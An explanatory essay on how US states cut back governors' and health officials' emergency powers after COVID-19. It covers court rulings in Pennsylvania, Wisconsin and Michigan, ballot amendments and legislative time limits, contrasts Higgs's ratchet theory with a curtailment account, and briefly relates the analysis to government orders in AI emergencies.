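# How emergency powers are cut back after a crisis, and what that means for AI emergencies

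## Emergency powers and the two accounts of what crises do to them

Emergency powers are legal powers that let officials do things in a crisis that ordinary law would forbid or delay, such as closing a business, confining a sick person at home or suspending a licensing rule. In the United States, a governor, a president or an agency usually first makes an emergency declaration, a formal finding that an emergency exists, which activates special statutory powers. Officials then use those powers to issue emergency orders, which bind the public much as a law does.

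Scholars disagree about what happens to emergency powers after a crisis. Some hold that government keeps much of the power it took on during the crisis. Others point to cases, especially COVID-19, in which officials used their powers aggressively and then lost some of them. Curtailment is a neutral term for any law, ruling or vote that removes, shortens or places conditions on an emergency power.

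### Who holds the power

In the United States, the power to respond to a public health emergency belongs mostly to the states. Each state has a general power, which lawyers call the police power, to make rules for the health, safety and welfare of its residents. The federal government has no equivalent. Its health powers come chiefly from its authority over interstate and foreign commerce, according to *Following the Science*, a study of governors' stay-at-home orders. Federal officials also cannot order a state to carry out federal standards, as Davis, Dedon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emergency powers and the pandemic*, so federal guidance on COVID-19 became binding in many places only because state and local governments wrote it into their own orders. Federal statutes do give presidents emergency powers, which Congress tried to rein in after Watergate, but the orders that shut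 shops and kept people at home in 2020 came from states and localities.

The classic statement of the states' power is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Massachusetts law required city and town boards of health to order vaccination whenever they thought it necessary for public health or safety, and set a five-dollar fine for adults who refused. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, the city's board ordered vaccination for every inhabitant who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. Henning Jacobson refused. A jury convicted him, the trial court fined him, and he took his case to the Supreme Court, arguing that compulsory vaccination invaded the liberty that the Fourteenth Amendment protects. The Court ruled against him by a vote of 7–2.

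Justice John Marshall Harlan's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, starts from the police power, which the states did not surrender when they joined the Union. Harlan denied that constitutional liberty means freedom from restraint at all times and in all circumstances. He thought it proper for the legislature to let a local board decide whether the outbreak called for compulsory vaccination, since its members lived there and presumably knew the subject. In his view, judges should overturn a health law only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or was beyond all question a plain invasion of constitutional rights. But he said courts could still protect a particular person against an arbitrary or unreasonable use of the power.

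*Jacobson* gave states a strong defense against challenges under the federal Constitution, but it gave health boards and governors no defense against their own legislatures. The Cambridge board had its power because Massachusetts lawmakers had delegated it, and they could have taken it back at their next session.

In practice, legislatures kept delegating power. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) traces this over more than two centuries. Maryland's charter of 1632 allowed emergency ordinances when "sudden accidents" kept the assembly from meeting. The first state constitutions, written by people who had just got rid of royal governors, gave the executive very little power. Later constitutions and statutes rebuilt the office, and legislatures added specific emergency powers because a governor can act the morning after a flood, when a legislature often can't.

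By 2020 every governor could declare some kind of emergency. Davis and colleagues counted at least 41 state and territorial statutes that gave the legislature a role, most often the right to end an emergency. At least eight states and two territories went further, for instance by requiring the legislature to ratify, or approve, any extension. Most states capped the length of a declaration, usually at 30 or 60 days, but a governor could generally renew it. Health officers, who head state and local health departments, also had their own power to isolate and quarantine people without a declaration.

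### One order from declaration to enforcement

Pennsylvania's business closure order of March 2020 was based on the state's Emergency Management Services Code, which both chambers of the legislature passed in 1978 without a vote against it. Under the code, as described in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Friends of D. DeVito, Pets. v. Wolf, Levine* (2020), a governor who has declared a disaster emergency may suspend regulations, move staff between agencies, compel evacuations, and control movement and the "occupancy of premises" within the disaster area. His orders have the force of law. The original bill would have let a declaration run for 30 days, but legislators lengthened that to 90, one of the longest periods in the country.

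Governor Tom Wolf made his declaration on 6 March 2020, when the state had two presumed cases. On 19 March he ordered every business that was not "life-sustaining" to close its physical premises. His staff built the list of exempt businesses from the Census Bureau's industry codes, then adjusted it to match a federal advisory on critical infrastructure. Enforcement, by threat of criminal prosecution, was postponed from 21 March to 23 March. A business that thought it had been misclassified could apply for a waiver.

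The state's highest court was the first body that could stop the order. On 24 March a group of petitioners, including a golf course, a real estate agent and the campaign committee of a legislative candidate named DeVito, asked it to strike the order down. The court took the case under its rarely used "King's Bench" jurisdiction, which lets it decide an urgent matter without waiting for a lower court, and ruled on 13 April. A central question was whether a virus is a "natural disaster". The code's definition lists events such as hurricanes, floods and fires and ends with "other catastrophe". The petitioners invoked an old canon of interpretation under which general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as the items before them. The majority replied that a tidal wave, a fire and an explosion have nothing in common except the damage and suffering they cause, and that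 a pandemic causes those too. The justices also found that Wolf had not usurped the legislature's power and that the closures were not a taking of property because they were temporary, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Friends of DeVito v. Wolf*.

The vote was 4–3, JD Supra reported. On 6 May the US Supreme Court declined to put the order on hold, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. By contrast, Joseph Postell recounts that courts in Michigan and Wisconsin, concerned that legislatures had handed their lawmaking power to the executive without adequate standards (the nondelegation problem), refused to read state statutes as authorizing such orders.

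The legislature was the second possible check. Under the code, the General Assembly could end a declaration at any time by a concurrent resolution, a vote of both chambers, which would also end the powers that depended on it. The 90-day limit was weaker than it looks, because the governor could renew a declaration on his own. The voters were the third check. Legislators who had failed to override Wolf's vetoes proposed an amendment to the state constitution that limited the governor's emergency powers, and Pennsylvanians adopted it on 18 May 2021, thirteen months after Wolf won in court.

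An order also needs people to carry it out. Pennsylvania's realtors told the court that delays had made the waiver process useless. *Covid and the Constitution*, in the Claremont Review of Books, reports that sheriffs were among those who pushed back against the restrictions in some other states.

Pennsylvania was typical that spring. All 55 governors of the states and territories declared an emergency, the first time that had happened over a single event. The Claremont Review of Books quotes a count of 32 states with stay-at-home orders in effect by the end of March, and *Following the Science* reports that 42 of the 50 state governors issued one within 19 days. Governors and health officers closed businesses and banned gatherings. They also used the declarations to loosen rules, letting health workers do jobs that their licenses did not normally cover and shielding them from liability.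 Most of the statutes they relied on were decades old and written for short disasters. Davis and colleagues trace much of the later controversy to the use of laws meant for storms and floods in a response that lasted for years.

### Two accounts of the aftermath

The best-known theory of how crises affect government predicts that little of this power would go away. The economic historian Robert Higgs set it out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which his publisher, the Independent Institute, summarizes in detail. Higgs argued that in a war or a depression, the usual resistance to new government powers weakens and officials take on new tasks. When the crisis ends, they give up some of them but never all, and the rest become the starting point for the next crisis. He called this the ratchet effect.

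Besides a pattern of rising budgets, Higgs described three ways that crises have lasting effects. Institutions survive and serve as models. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation of the Depression, for example, was modeled on the War Finance Corporation of the First World War. Some people profit from the new arrangements and lobby to keep them, as defense contractors did after 1945. Public opinion also shifts, and Higgs thought this was the most important legacy, because people who have lived with federal control of wages and prices find the next intervention less strange. He did not think a crisis was enough by itself to expand government. In the depression of the 1890s, when unemployment was 18 percent according to the summary, President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief on principle, and the political climate allowed him to.

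Others have extended the model much further. A writer at Econlib, an economics site, found ratchets in the surveillance after the September 11 attacks and in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial regulation law that followed the 2008 crisis, and expected another from COVID-19. Dodd-Frank is an awkward example because it also cut back the Federal Reserve's emergency lending powers. Hall and Yonk, who introduced a symposium on Higgs's framework, have each applied it, Hall to atomic weapons and Yonk to policy toward China.

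Sweden's history is a good argument against the view that crises are the main cause of big government. As the economist Tyler Cowen points out in a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), Sweden stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. But this doesn't settle whether a crisis adds powers that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

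*Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), by the law professors Posner and Vermeule, who wrote about executive power after September 11, makes the sharper objection. They argue that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism to explain why powers would expand easily but then be unable to contract. They concede that executive power has grown over the long run, but think technology and demography explain this better than a series of emergencies does, and they note that individual rights have grown as well. They are equally unpersuaded by the optimistic version of the theory, in which emergencies push the law toward liberty. On their view, emergencies may not push the law in any consistent direction.

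Higgs's own examples partly explain why some crisis measures last, and they also show where his theory is likely to fail. Spending programs and agencies create beneficiaries who will fight to keep them. A power to forbid things, such as a governor's authority to close restaurants, mostly creates people with a grievance, because hardly anyone earns a living from it and restaurant owners remember the closures.

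The record since 2020 fits that guess fairly well. Davis and colleagues found more than 750 bills in the 2020 and 2021 sessions to limit the emergency powers of governors and state health officials. At least 70 passed, and at least 25 states enacted limits on public health powers. Schwab, who looks only at governors' powers, counts sixteen states with about 43 percent of the US population. Legislatures acted directly in fifteen of them, and in Michigan a court cut the governor's powers at the legislature's urging. None of these authors is neutral. Schwab was Pennsylvania's General Counsel, and Davis's team came from the associations of governors and state health officials and from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But anyone can check their counts of enacted laws.

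Over the same two years, at least 19 states let more kinds of people give vaccines or otherwise expanded the vaccination workforce, often by turning emergency orders into statute. Arkansas had both a ratchet and a curtailment in 2021, when its legislature let pharmacists prescribe and give vaccines to children as young as three and reserved to itself the power to impose any future mask requirement.

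Legislatures can also cut back government powers after the government wins a court case unrelated to any emergency. When the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take private homes for redevelopment in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), 43 state legislatures responded by strengthening protections for property. Econlib's *State Legislatures Have Reined in Public Health Bureaucracies* cites that figure and asks whether lockdowns might provoke the same reaction. The figure comes from the Institute for Justice, which represented the homeowners, and does not measure how much protection each law added.

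The curtailment account has trouble explaining the 34 states that, by Schwab's count, did not curtail their governors' powers. Every governor declared an emergency and most issued stay-at-home orders, so heavy use of emergency powers cannot be the whole cause of curtailment.

### Authority, capacity and willingness

A government can lose three separate things. One is legal authority, meaning what statutes and courts permit, which can get too much attention because laws are easy to count. Idaho reduced this authority in 2021 when it barred the governor from changing any provision of the state code during an emergency. Governors in many states may make such changes.

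Capacity means having staff who can use the authority. Officials in Pennsylvania had to sort the state's businesses into two lists within days and then answer the waiver requests. A health department that has lost its experienced people may keep every power it had in 2019 but be unable to run a quarantine.

The third is political willingness, meaning whether officials will use a power they hold and whether the public will accept it. Eight governors who had declared emergencies issued no stay-at-home order in the spring of 2020, and it is unlikely that all eight lacked the legal power to issue one. Higgs's claim about ideology concerns willingness, since he argues that each crisis makes people readier to accept the next intervention. The curtailment account implies the opposite, at least for orders that people resented.

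These losses can happen separately, and some take longer to reverse than others. A legislature can restore a statute in one session, while a department may need years to replace its staff. Lost willingness to use a power doesn't show up in the law, and nobody can be sure of it until the next emergency. Counting new laws can therefore overstate the loss, as when a legislature abolishes a power that no governor would have dared to use again. It can also understate the loss, as when the law stays the same but health officers resign and their successors decide to act more cautiously.

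Forceful government action in one AI emergency, such as an order to take a dangerous model offline, might leave officials with less authority, capacity or willingness to act in the next. If it would, they have to weigh that loss against the harm they could prevent by acting now.

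## State courts and voters who ended governors' emergency orders

Pennsylvania's highest court let Governor Wolf's closure order stand in April 2020. A month later Wisconsin's highest court threw out a similar order, and in October Michigan's highest court ruled that its governor had been acting without legal authority since the end of April. All three states had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature. The courts were deciding what old state laws allowed and how a legislature can take back power it has given away, not whether the restrictions were wise. Voters also voted on how legislatures can take back power.

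### Wisconsin

Governor Tony Evers of Wisconsin declared a public health emergency on 12 March 2020. Under state law a declaration ends after 60 days unless the legislature extends it, but the stay-at-home order that reached the court didn't depend on his declaration. Andrea Palm, whom Evers had chosen to run the state's Department of Health Services, issued Emergency Order 28 on 16 April under a public health statute that lets the department take "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases". The order told everyone in the state to stay at home until 26 May, closed businesses she considered non-essential and banned gatherings of any size between households. Violators risked 30 days in jail. Four days later she issued a second order, with no end date, that set conditions for easing the first.

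The Wisconsin legislature went straight to the state's highest court on 21 April 2020. The court struck the order down in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, decided 4–3 on 13 May. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, writing for the majority, gave two separate reasons.

Roggensack's first reason was procedural. A Wisconsin agency has to follow a set process to make a "rule", and state law counts any "general order of general application" as one. Palm argued that her order was not general because it responded to a specific, temporary situation. Roggensack thought the test was whom the order bound. She relied on a 1979 case in which the court had treated a flood-plain zoning ordinance as a rule because it applied to a generally described class of people that others could later join. Order 28 applied to everyone in Wisconsin, including people who entered the state later. Roggensack concluded that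 Palm should have used emergency rulemaking, which skips the usual notice and hearings and produces a rule that lasts 150 days unless a legislative committee extends it. She added that people can be jailed for violating an agency's directive only if the agency properly issued it as a rule.

Her second reason was that even if Palm did not need to make a rule, she had exceeded the statute. The statute let the department quarantine people who were infected or suspected of infection, but Palm had confined everyone. A 2011 Wisconsin law bars agencies from enforcing requirements that no statute or rule explicitly authorizes, so Roggensack would not read "all emergency measures" as granting unlimited power. She declined to specify what the department could do. She left in place only the order's closure of schools, which another part of the statute plainly allowed.

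Justice Rebecca Dallet, in dissent, made the stronger argument about the statute's wording. The legislature had authorized the department to make rules "or issue orders", and had provided that either could apply to the whole state. If every statewide order is a rule, the power to issue statewide orders adds almost nothing. Dallet also examined how long a rule would take, counting 11 to 13 steps in emergency rulemaking. The briefs estimated that these steps would take 18 to 49 days, while the legislature's lawyer thought he could complete most of them in 12 days. *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (Henning and Grosz 2020), a brief by the legislature's nonpartisan legal staff, put the minimum at about two weeks.

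Palm issued her first stay-at-home order on 24 March, twelve days after Evers declared the emergency. Even by the legislature's estimate, a rule would not have been ready any sooner. But by the time of Order 28, five weeks had passed since the declaration, and Roggensack could fairly say that the department had had time to follow the procedure.

Justice Brian Hagedorn, a conservative, also dissented. He agreed with Palm that an order responding to one set of facts is not a rule. On the second question, he objected that the legislature was the wrong plaintiff, because its job is to write laws, and people harmed by an order should sue over how officials enforce it. He wrote that the legislature might have "buyer's remorse" about the broad power it had given the department, but judges still had to read the law as written.

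The legislature had asked the court to wait six days so that the department could write a replacement, but the majority did not, and the order ended the same evening. Roggensack wrote that she trusted the two sides had been working together on a lawful rule, but they had not. The department started on one and gave up within days, when it became clear that Republican legislators would block it. In October 2020 Palm issued another order, which limited indoor gatherings, usually to 25 percent of a building's capacity. The Wisconsin Supreme Court later held that this too was a rule that she had failed to make properly.

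The *Palm* majority left the governor's own emergency powers intact, and Evers kept using them. His first declaration expired on 11 May 2020. Hamilton Consulting's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Rules Against Gov. Evers in Public Health Emergency Case* lists new ones in July, September and November 2020 and January 2021. The statewide mask mandate depended on these declarations. On 4 February 2021 the legislature revoked the latest one by joint resolution, a vote of both chambers that does not go to the governor. The Wisconsin Legislature (2021) complained to the court that Evers issued another within hours.

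Jeré Fabick, a businessman, had already sued. He had standing as a taxpayer because the state was paying part of the cost of deploying the National Guard under the declarations. On 31 March 2021, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ended the declarations and the mask mandate in *Fabick v. Evers*, also by a 4–3 vote. Hagedorn wrote the majority opinion this time. He reasoned that the 60-day limit and the legislature's power to revoke a declaration would have no effect if a governor could declare the same emergency again on day 61 or on the day the legislature revoked it.

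Evers argued that each declaration responded to new conditions, such as a surge in cases or the threatened loss of federal food benefits, and the three dissenters agreed that new facts could justify a new declaration. Hagedorn replied that COVID-19 had never gone away and that any governor could find something new to cite in the "whereas" clauses. The history of the law supports him. In the 1950s a Wisconsin governor who declared an emergency had to call the legislature into session. In 1959 legislators replaced that requirement with time limits. When they added public health emergencies in 2002, they borrowed much of a model statute but left out the provision letting the governor renew a declaration every 30 days.

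Hagedorn's two votes are easier to explain by his method than by his politics. In *Palm* he thought the legislature had written a broad power and was bound by it, and in *Fabick* he thought it had written one that lasted only a short time, which bound the governor. Five other justices took the same side in both cases. Between the two cases, Jill Karofsky replaced Daniel Kelly, who had joined the majority in *Palm*, and she dissented in *Fabick*. Hagedorn's move from dissent to majority made up for the lost vote, so both decisions were 4–3.

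The Wisconsin Supreme Court had a liberal majority by 2025, and its decision that year in *Tony Evers v. Howard Marklein* weakened *Palm* without mentioning it. The case concerned a ban on conversion therapy by licensed counselors and an update to the building code, not emergencies. A committee of ten legislators had held up both. The committee could block any agency's rule, and four members could do so if only six attended. Four justices held that this power was unconstitutional. They adopted the reasoning of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court ended the "legislative veto" in Congress. Under that reasoning, legislators who want to change the rights or duties of anyone outside the legislature have to pass a bill through both chambers and send it to the governor.

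Much of the power legislators gained from *Palm* came through this committee, which could suspend health orders once they had to be issued as rules, as Dallet had warned in 2020. After *Marklein*, the department must still use emergency rulemaking and have explicit statutory authority, but legislators who oppose a rule have to pass a law, which the governor may veto, or go to court. Evers (2025) told his cabinet in August that agencies no longer had to wait for committee review once he had approved a rule. The Legislative Reference Bureau soon received 27 rules for publication, 13 of which the committee had not yet reviewed, according to Hamilton Consulting's *Separation of Powers and Rulemaking Dispute Continues*.

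Grosz (2025), in *Evers v. Marklein II*, warned agencies that it was unclear whether other steps in the process would survive and that following them was the safe course. The court struck down five provisions but not the committee's power to extend an emergency rule past 150 days, so a long pandemic could renew the dispute.

*Marklein* threatens only part of *Fabick*. It does not affect the 60-day limit, which ends a declaration without a vote. But when legislators revoke a declaration by joint resolution, they take powers away from the governor and the health department without sending him a bill, which the *Marklein* majority said they may not do. The majority did not discuss the emergency statute, so applying its reasoning to revocations is an inference. Pennsylvania's court had already reached the same conclusion about a similar law in 2020.

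### Michigan

Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan could use two emergency laws. The Emergency Management Act of 1976 let her declare an emergency for 28 days, after which she needed the legislature's approval to extend it. The Emergency Powers of the Governor Act of 1945, passed two years after a deadly race riot in Detroit, had no time limit. In April 2020 the legislature extended her declaration to the end of the month and then refused to extend it again. On 30 April Whitmer ended the emergency under the 1976 law, declared a new one under the same law, and announced that an emergency continued under the 1945 law regardless.

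Three medical businesses and a patient sued in federal court over Whitmer's order stopping nonessential procedures, and the federal judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court to interpret the state laws. The court answered on 2 October 2020 in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court*. All seven justices agreed that Whitmer could not get around the 28-day limit by ending an emergency and declaring it again, as Foley & Lardner's *Michigan Supreme Court Sets Limits on Emergency Powers of Governor* reports. Wisconsin's Hagedorn cited this part of the ruling in *Fabick* six months later. The justices split 4–3 on the 1945 law, which the majority held unconstitutional under the nondelegation doctrine.

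This doctrine limits how much lawmaking a legislature may pass on to others. Modern legislatures delegate all the time, for instance by telling an environmental agency to set pollution limits. Courts allow this as long as the statute contains a standard that guides the official and lets judges check the official's decisions. The federal test is easy to pass, and the US Supreme Court last struck down a statute for failing it in 1935. State courts apply their own constitutions and can be stricter. In Michigan, the standards must be as precise as the subject requires or permits.

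The 1945 law let a governor who had proclaimed an emergency issue "reasonable" orders that she considered "necessary" to protect life and property or bring the emergency under control. Justice Stephen Markman, writing for the majority, thought a power this broad needed much tighter standards. Whitmer could regulate nearly every part of daily life in the state, which is a legislature's work, for as long as she thought an emergency lasted. Markman thought that "reasonable" and "necessary" ruled out hardly anything, since no governor issues an order that she considers unreasonable or unnecessary. The same two words might have been enough in a law limited to a few days or to a short list of measures.

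Chief Justice Bridget McCormack and two colleagues dissented on this point. In a later opinion in a related Michigan Supreme Court case, she wrote that the law was valid under any reasonable reading of state or federal precedents, and that this was why the majority had relied so heavily on a nonbinding opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch. In that opinion, a 2019 dissent, Gorsuch had argued for a much stricter nondelegation doctrine. McCormack's criticism had merit, because the majority had no Michigan case in which judges had struck down an emergency law under the doctrine. Ballotpedia's *Nondelegation doctrine resurfaces in challenge to Michigan coronavirus orders (2020)* called the decision a revival of the doctrine.

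In Wisconsin, Roggensack had also used the doctrine as a reason to read Palm's powers narrowly, so that she would not have to decide whether the statute was constitutional. In Michigan, Justice David Viviano would have preferred a similarly narrow reading, under which the 1945 law did not cover epidemics at all. He joined the others in striking it down only because they read it more broadly. The narrow reading would have left future governors the 1945 law for riots and floods.

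Lawyers were at first unsure what the ruling had changed. It answered questions from a federal judge, so it had no immediate legal effect and the orders were still technically in force, as ICLE (2020), a training body for Michigan lawyers, explained on 5 October. The court settled the matter on 12 October by ruling the same way in a suit brought by the legislature. Whitmer had lost both of her emergency laws for COVID-19, but within about a week of the first ruling her health director had reissued much of what she had ordered, including the mask requirement and the limits on gatherings, under a separate public health code from 1978.

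A petition campaign called Unlock Michigan had been trying to repeal the 1945 law since the summer, and it handed in more than half a million signatures on 2 October, the day of the ruling. Under Michigan's constitution, a petition with enough valid signatures sends a proposed law to the legislature first. If both chambers adopt it within 40 session days, it becomes law and the governor cannot veto it. Otherwise it goes on the ballot. The Republican majorities in both chambers adopted the repeal in July 2021, so it never went to a popular vote, though people often say it did.

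The signatures are weak evidence of what the public wanted, since the campaign paid people to collect many of them and nobody counted those who refused to sign. The repeal mattered even though the court had already voided the law. A later majority could overturn the 4–3 ruling, much as Wisconsin's justices overturned two of their own precedents in *Marklein*, but it couldn't bring back a statute that the legislature had repealed.

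### Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's emergency code provided that the legislature could end an emergency by concurrent resolution. In June 2020 both chambers passed a resolution ordering Governor Wolf to end his declaration, but he did not comply. Joseph Scarnati, the senior Republican in the state senate, and other legislators sued to enforce it, and the state supreme court again took the case directly.

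In *Wolf v. Scarnati*, decided on 1 July 2020, a majority of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court sided with the governor. The state constitution requires the General Assembly to present almost every concurrent resolution to the governor, who can sign or veto it like a bill. Legislators had not presented their resolution to end Wolf's emergency declaration, so it had no legal force. The majority said it took no view on whether Wolf's response to the pandemic was good policy. Legislators had appeared able to end an emergency by a simple majority vote, but the ruling meant they needed two-thirds of each chamber whenever the governor disagreed, and Republicans did not have two-thirds.

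Legislators got around this by amending the constitution, a process in which Pennsylvania's governor has no vote. Both chambers must pass an amendment in two successive legislative sessions before it goes to the voters. The General Assembly passed the proposals in July 2020 and again in early 2021, and they appeared on the ballot on 18 May.

The first of Pennsylvania's two constitutional amendments added an exception to the rule on presenting resolutions to the governor, so that a simple majority of both chambers can end or extend a disaster declaration without the governor's approval. The second added a section that limits a declaration to 21 days unless the General Assembly extends it by concurrent resolution. The old code had allowed 90 days. When a declaration expires, the governor may not issue a new one based on "the same or substantially similar facts and circumstances" unless the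 General Assembly agrees. Pennsylvania thus put in its constitution the limit on repeat declarations that Wisconsin's court had found in a statute seven weeks earlier in *Fabick*.

Wolf's administration wrote the ballot questions, and Republicans complained that the wording was slanted. The administration described the first amendment as "removing the existing check and balance" of sending a resolution to the governor, and wrote in the second question that declarations would expire after 21 days "regardless of the severity of the emergency". Both amendments passed anyway, each with a little over half of the vote. Legislators ended the COVID-19 declaration in June, and a separate declaration on opioid overdoses, which Wolf had been renewing since 2018, lapsed that summer.

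This is the clearest case in which a state's voters were asked directly about a governor's emergency powers while many of them were living under the orders. They chose to cut the powers back, despite a warning against doing so in the ballot language. The result is limited evidence, however, because the margins were small and the vote took place at a spring primary in an odd-numbered year, when turnout is low.

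### The 2022 measures

In November 2022, legislatures in four other states put constitutional amendments on the ballot to strengthen their power relative to the governor's, partly out of frustration with pandemic orders. Three of the four amendments failed.

Only the governor can call Kentucky's legislature into a special session. This became contentious in 2020, when Governor Andy Beshear issued his emergency orders after legislators had gone home. They later passed limits on his powers, which led to long litigation. They also proposed an amendment that would have let the leaders of the two chambers call members back for up to 12 days a year, but voters rejected it. Arkansas voters rejected a similar proposal by a wide margin. Idaho voters narrowly approved a version that requires the legislature to meet if 60 percent of the members of each chamber ask for it in writing.

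Kansas instead proposed letting the legislature cancel or suspend agency rules by a simple majority. The Kansas Supreme Court had struck down this kind of legislative veto in 1984, and Wisconsin's court would do the same in 2025. Voters rejected the Kansas proposal by about one percentage point.

The four measures asked voters to give legislators more general powers, over when they could meet or which rules they could cancel, rather than to limit a governor's emergency powers directly. By late 2022, most of the orders that had angered people were gone. The Pennsylvania amendments also gave legislators more power, but specifically over emergencies, which voters had just lived through. Five elections are too few to prove that this explains the different results, but they are evidence against the idea that voters in Republican-leaning states would support any check on the executive that legislators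 proposed.

### Whether the courts were right

The best argument for the rulings is that a pandemic is a different kind of emergency from the ones these laws were written for. In a forest fire, to use Roggensack's example, the governor acts alone because the legislature has no time to debate, but a pandemic lasts for months and legislators can meet. Governors and health officials were deciding who could work and who could hold a funeral, and people who disobeyed could be jailed. In a democracy, those decisions belong to legislators, who have to defend their votes. A time limit lets a legislature delegate its power temporarily, and in both Wisconsin and Michigan the governor had found a way to keep using that power past the limit without the legislature's approval.

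A legislature can give a governor emergency power with an ordinary majority and the governor's signature, but taking it back by statute usually requires two-thirds of both chambers, because the governor who holds the power will veto the bill. The veto may be the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule say the ratchet theory lacks. *Wolf v. Scarnati* made the problem worse in Pennsylvania by preventing the legislature from ending an emergency by resolution without the governor's signature, and *Marklein* may do the same in Wisconsin. Powers that expire on their own avoid the problem, so it mattered a great deal that the courts in *Fabick* and the Michigan case refused to let governors extend theirs by redeclaring the same emergency.

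The argument against these limits is that they can slow the response to an emergency. Dallet's count of the steps in rulemaking is hard to rebut for the first weeks of an outbreak, when a two-week delay can let cases multiply several times over. *Palm* is more vulnerable to this objection than *Fabick*, because Hagedorn's reading still leaves a Wisconsin governor 60 days to act alone, whereas Roggensack's requires the health department to go through rulemaking for any order that covers the general public. The governor's 60 days soften the effect of *Palm*, but Henning and Grosz note that the *Palm* majority did not decide whether the governor's own orders would also count as rules.

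Another criticism is that judges found new limits in old laws in the middle of a crisis. Michigan's 1945 act was 75 years old, and the state's Court of Appeals had upheld Whitmer's use of it in August 2020. Wisconsin's legislature had met several times while Palm's first stay-at-home order was in force, including in two special sessions, without changing the statute or challenging the order. In March 2020, officials in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan were all relying on broadly worded laws. A careful lawyer could not have predicted that the orders would survive in Pennsylvania and fall in the other two states, each time by a single vote.

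The courts could also strike orders down but not replace them, which favored whichever side preferred to have no order. Until *Fabick*, the emergency continued if Evers and the legislature could not agree, but after the ruling it stayed over unless they did. Wisconsin's legislators did not pass a mask law after 31 March 2021, and they did not need to, because they preferred to have no mandate.

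## Legislatures that put time limits on emergency orders

After *Fabick*, Wisconsin's legislators could end an emergency by not voting to extend it. Elsewhere, lawmakers who objected to a governor's orders usually had to change the statutes that authorized them. COVID-19 had disrupted many legislative sessions in 2020, so lawmakers' first good opportunity came in 2021, when nearly every state legislature considered bills to limit emergency powers.

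### Counting the laws

The Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University counted 1,531 bills on emergency health authority that state legislators introduced between 1 January 2021 and 20 May 2022. Of these, 191 became law, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. Sixty-five of the laws, in 25 states, limited emergency authority, and 17 laws, in 12 states, strengthened it. Most of the laws, 163, regulated particular measures such as masks and vaccines. Some laws did more than one of these things.

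A narrower count by the center's researchers, *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022), lists 21 states with laws in force that limited what a governor or state health officials could order. Fourteen of those states also limited local health officials. The list omits Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where governors lost powers through a constitutional amendment, court rulings and a petition.

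KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*, published earlier, in September 2021, gave a higher count of at least 26 states. It included any law that permanently weakened the government's authority to protect public health, so a state could be counted just for banning vaccine passports.

The counts agree more closely when they cover only emergency powers in the strict sense. KFF Health News found at least 15 states that had limited them. Davis and colleagues found 15 states that passed laws on governors' emergency authority in 2021, which matches the number of legislatures in Schwab's count. The figures "more than half the states" and "about a third of the states," which appear in different articles, probably come from the same laws, sorted differently.

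Most of the laws passed within a short period. The Temple list had 11 states in June 2021 and 19 by early November, according to Medical Xpress (2021), and only two more joined in the following six months. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2024) has since extended its record of enacted laws to September 2024. The record includes laws that strengthen health powers as well as laws that cut them, so its finding that most states have legislated since 2021 does not mean that most have cut those powers. A count of enacted laws also includes laws that have since expired or been struck down. Indiana, for example, was on the list of 21 states two weeks before its supreme court struck down one of its main new laws.

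### What the laws changed

Many of the laws include a sunset clause, which ends a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it. Several took the power to renew away from the governor and required the legislature to ratify any extension. In Montana, a declaration now ends after 21 days unless a majority of each chamber extends it. The legislature normally meets only every other year, so the law also allows the secretary of state to poll members about an extension to 45 days. Wyoming set a 10-day limit on orders that restrict people's movement or activities.

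Other laws let legislators end an emergency or an order early. New York's legislature gained the power to end a declaration by concurrent resolution. In Arkansas and Kansas, small councils of legislators can cancel certain health orders while the full legislature is away. These laws have the same weakness as the law in *Wolf v. Scarnati*, at least in states whose constitutions require legislators to send such decisions to the governor.

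North Dakota shifted a decision from an appointed official to an elected one by letting its state health officer issue a statewide order only if the governor has declared a statewide disaster or emergency. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing, promoted a model bill on emergency powers. Jonathon Hauenschild of the council told KFF Health News that governors had been delegating a lot of authority to health officials, whom they had often appointed.

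Some states gave county politicians power over health orders. Idaho's county commissioners can veto countywide orders, and Indiana's can review them. The Indiana law weakened the position of David Welsh, the health officer in rural Ripley County, without his commissioners having to overrule him. He told KFF Health News that people stopped calling him about COVID-19 violations as soon as the law passed, like "turning off a light switch", because they knew that the commissioners could overrule him.

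Kansas, the first state to limit emergency orders in 2021, went further with SB 40, which lets a county replace the governor's order with a less strict one. Moran-McCabe and Baumle found no other state that allowed this. The rule suits a state whose counties differ a great deal in population and infection rates, but it makes a statewide measure hard to sustain against a virus that crosses county lines. SB 40 also moved the power to close schools from health officials to school boards.

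Utah was the only state in Moran-McCabe and Baumle's count to limit both state and local health officials in four ways. Its legislature restricted their ability to issue emergency orders, limited how long the orders last and what they may contain, and allowed itself or another body to end them.

### Kentucky

Kentucky's Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, and its Republican legislature fought for most of 2021 over a time limit on his emergency orders. Beshear had declared an emergency on 6 March 2020 under the state's emergency management statute, and the legislature approved his declaration later that month. In June 2020, three business owners in northern Kentucky sued over his orders. The Republican attorney general, Daniel Cameron, joined them, and a county judge blocked the orders.

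The Kentucky Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Beshear v. Acree* in November 2020, a month after Michigan's highest court struck down its governor's broadest emergency law. The Kentucky justices found that Beshear had properly invoked his powers and had not violated the separation of powers, according to JURIST's *Kentucky Supreme Court upholds governor's COVID-19 mandates*. But they added that legislators had given Beshear these powers and could amend or revoke them.

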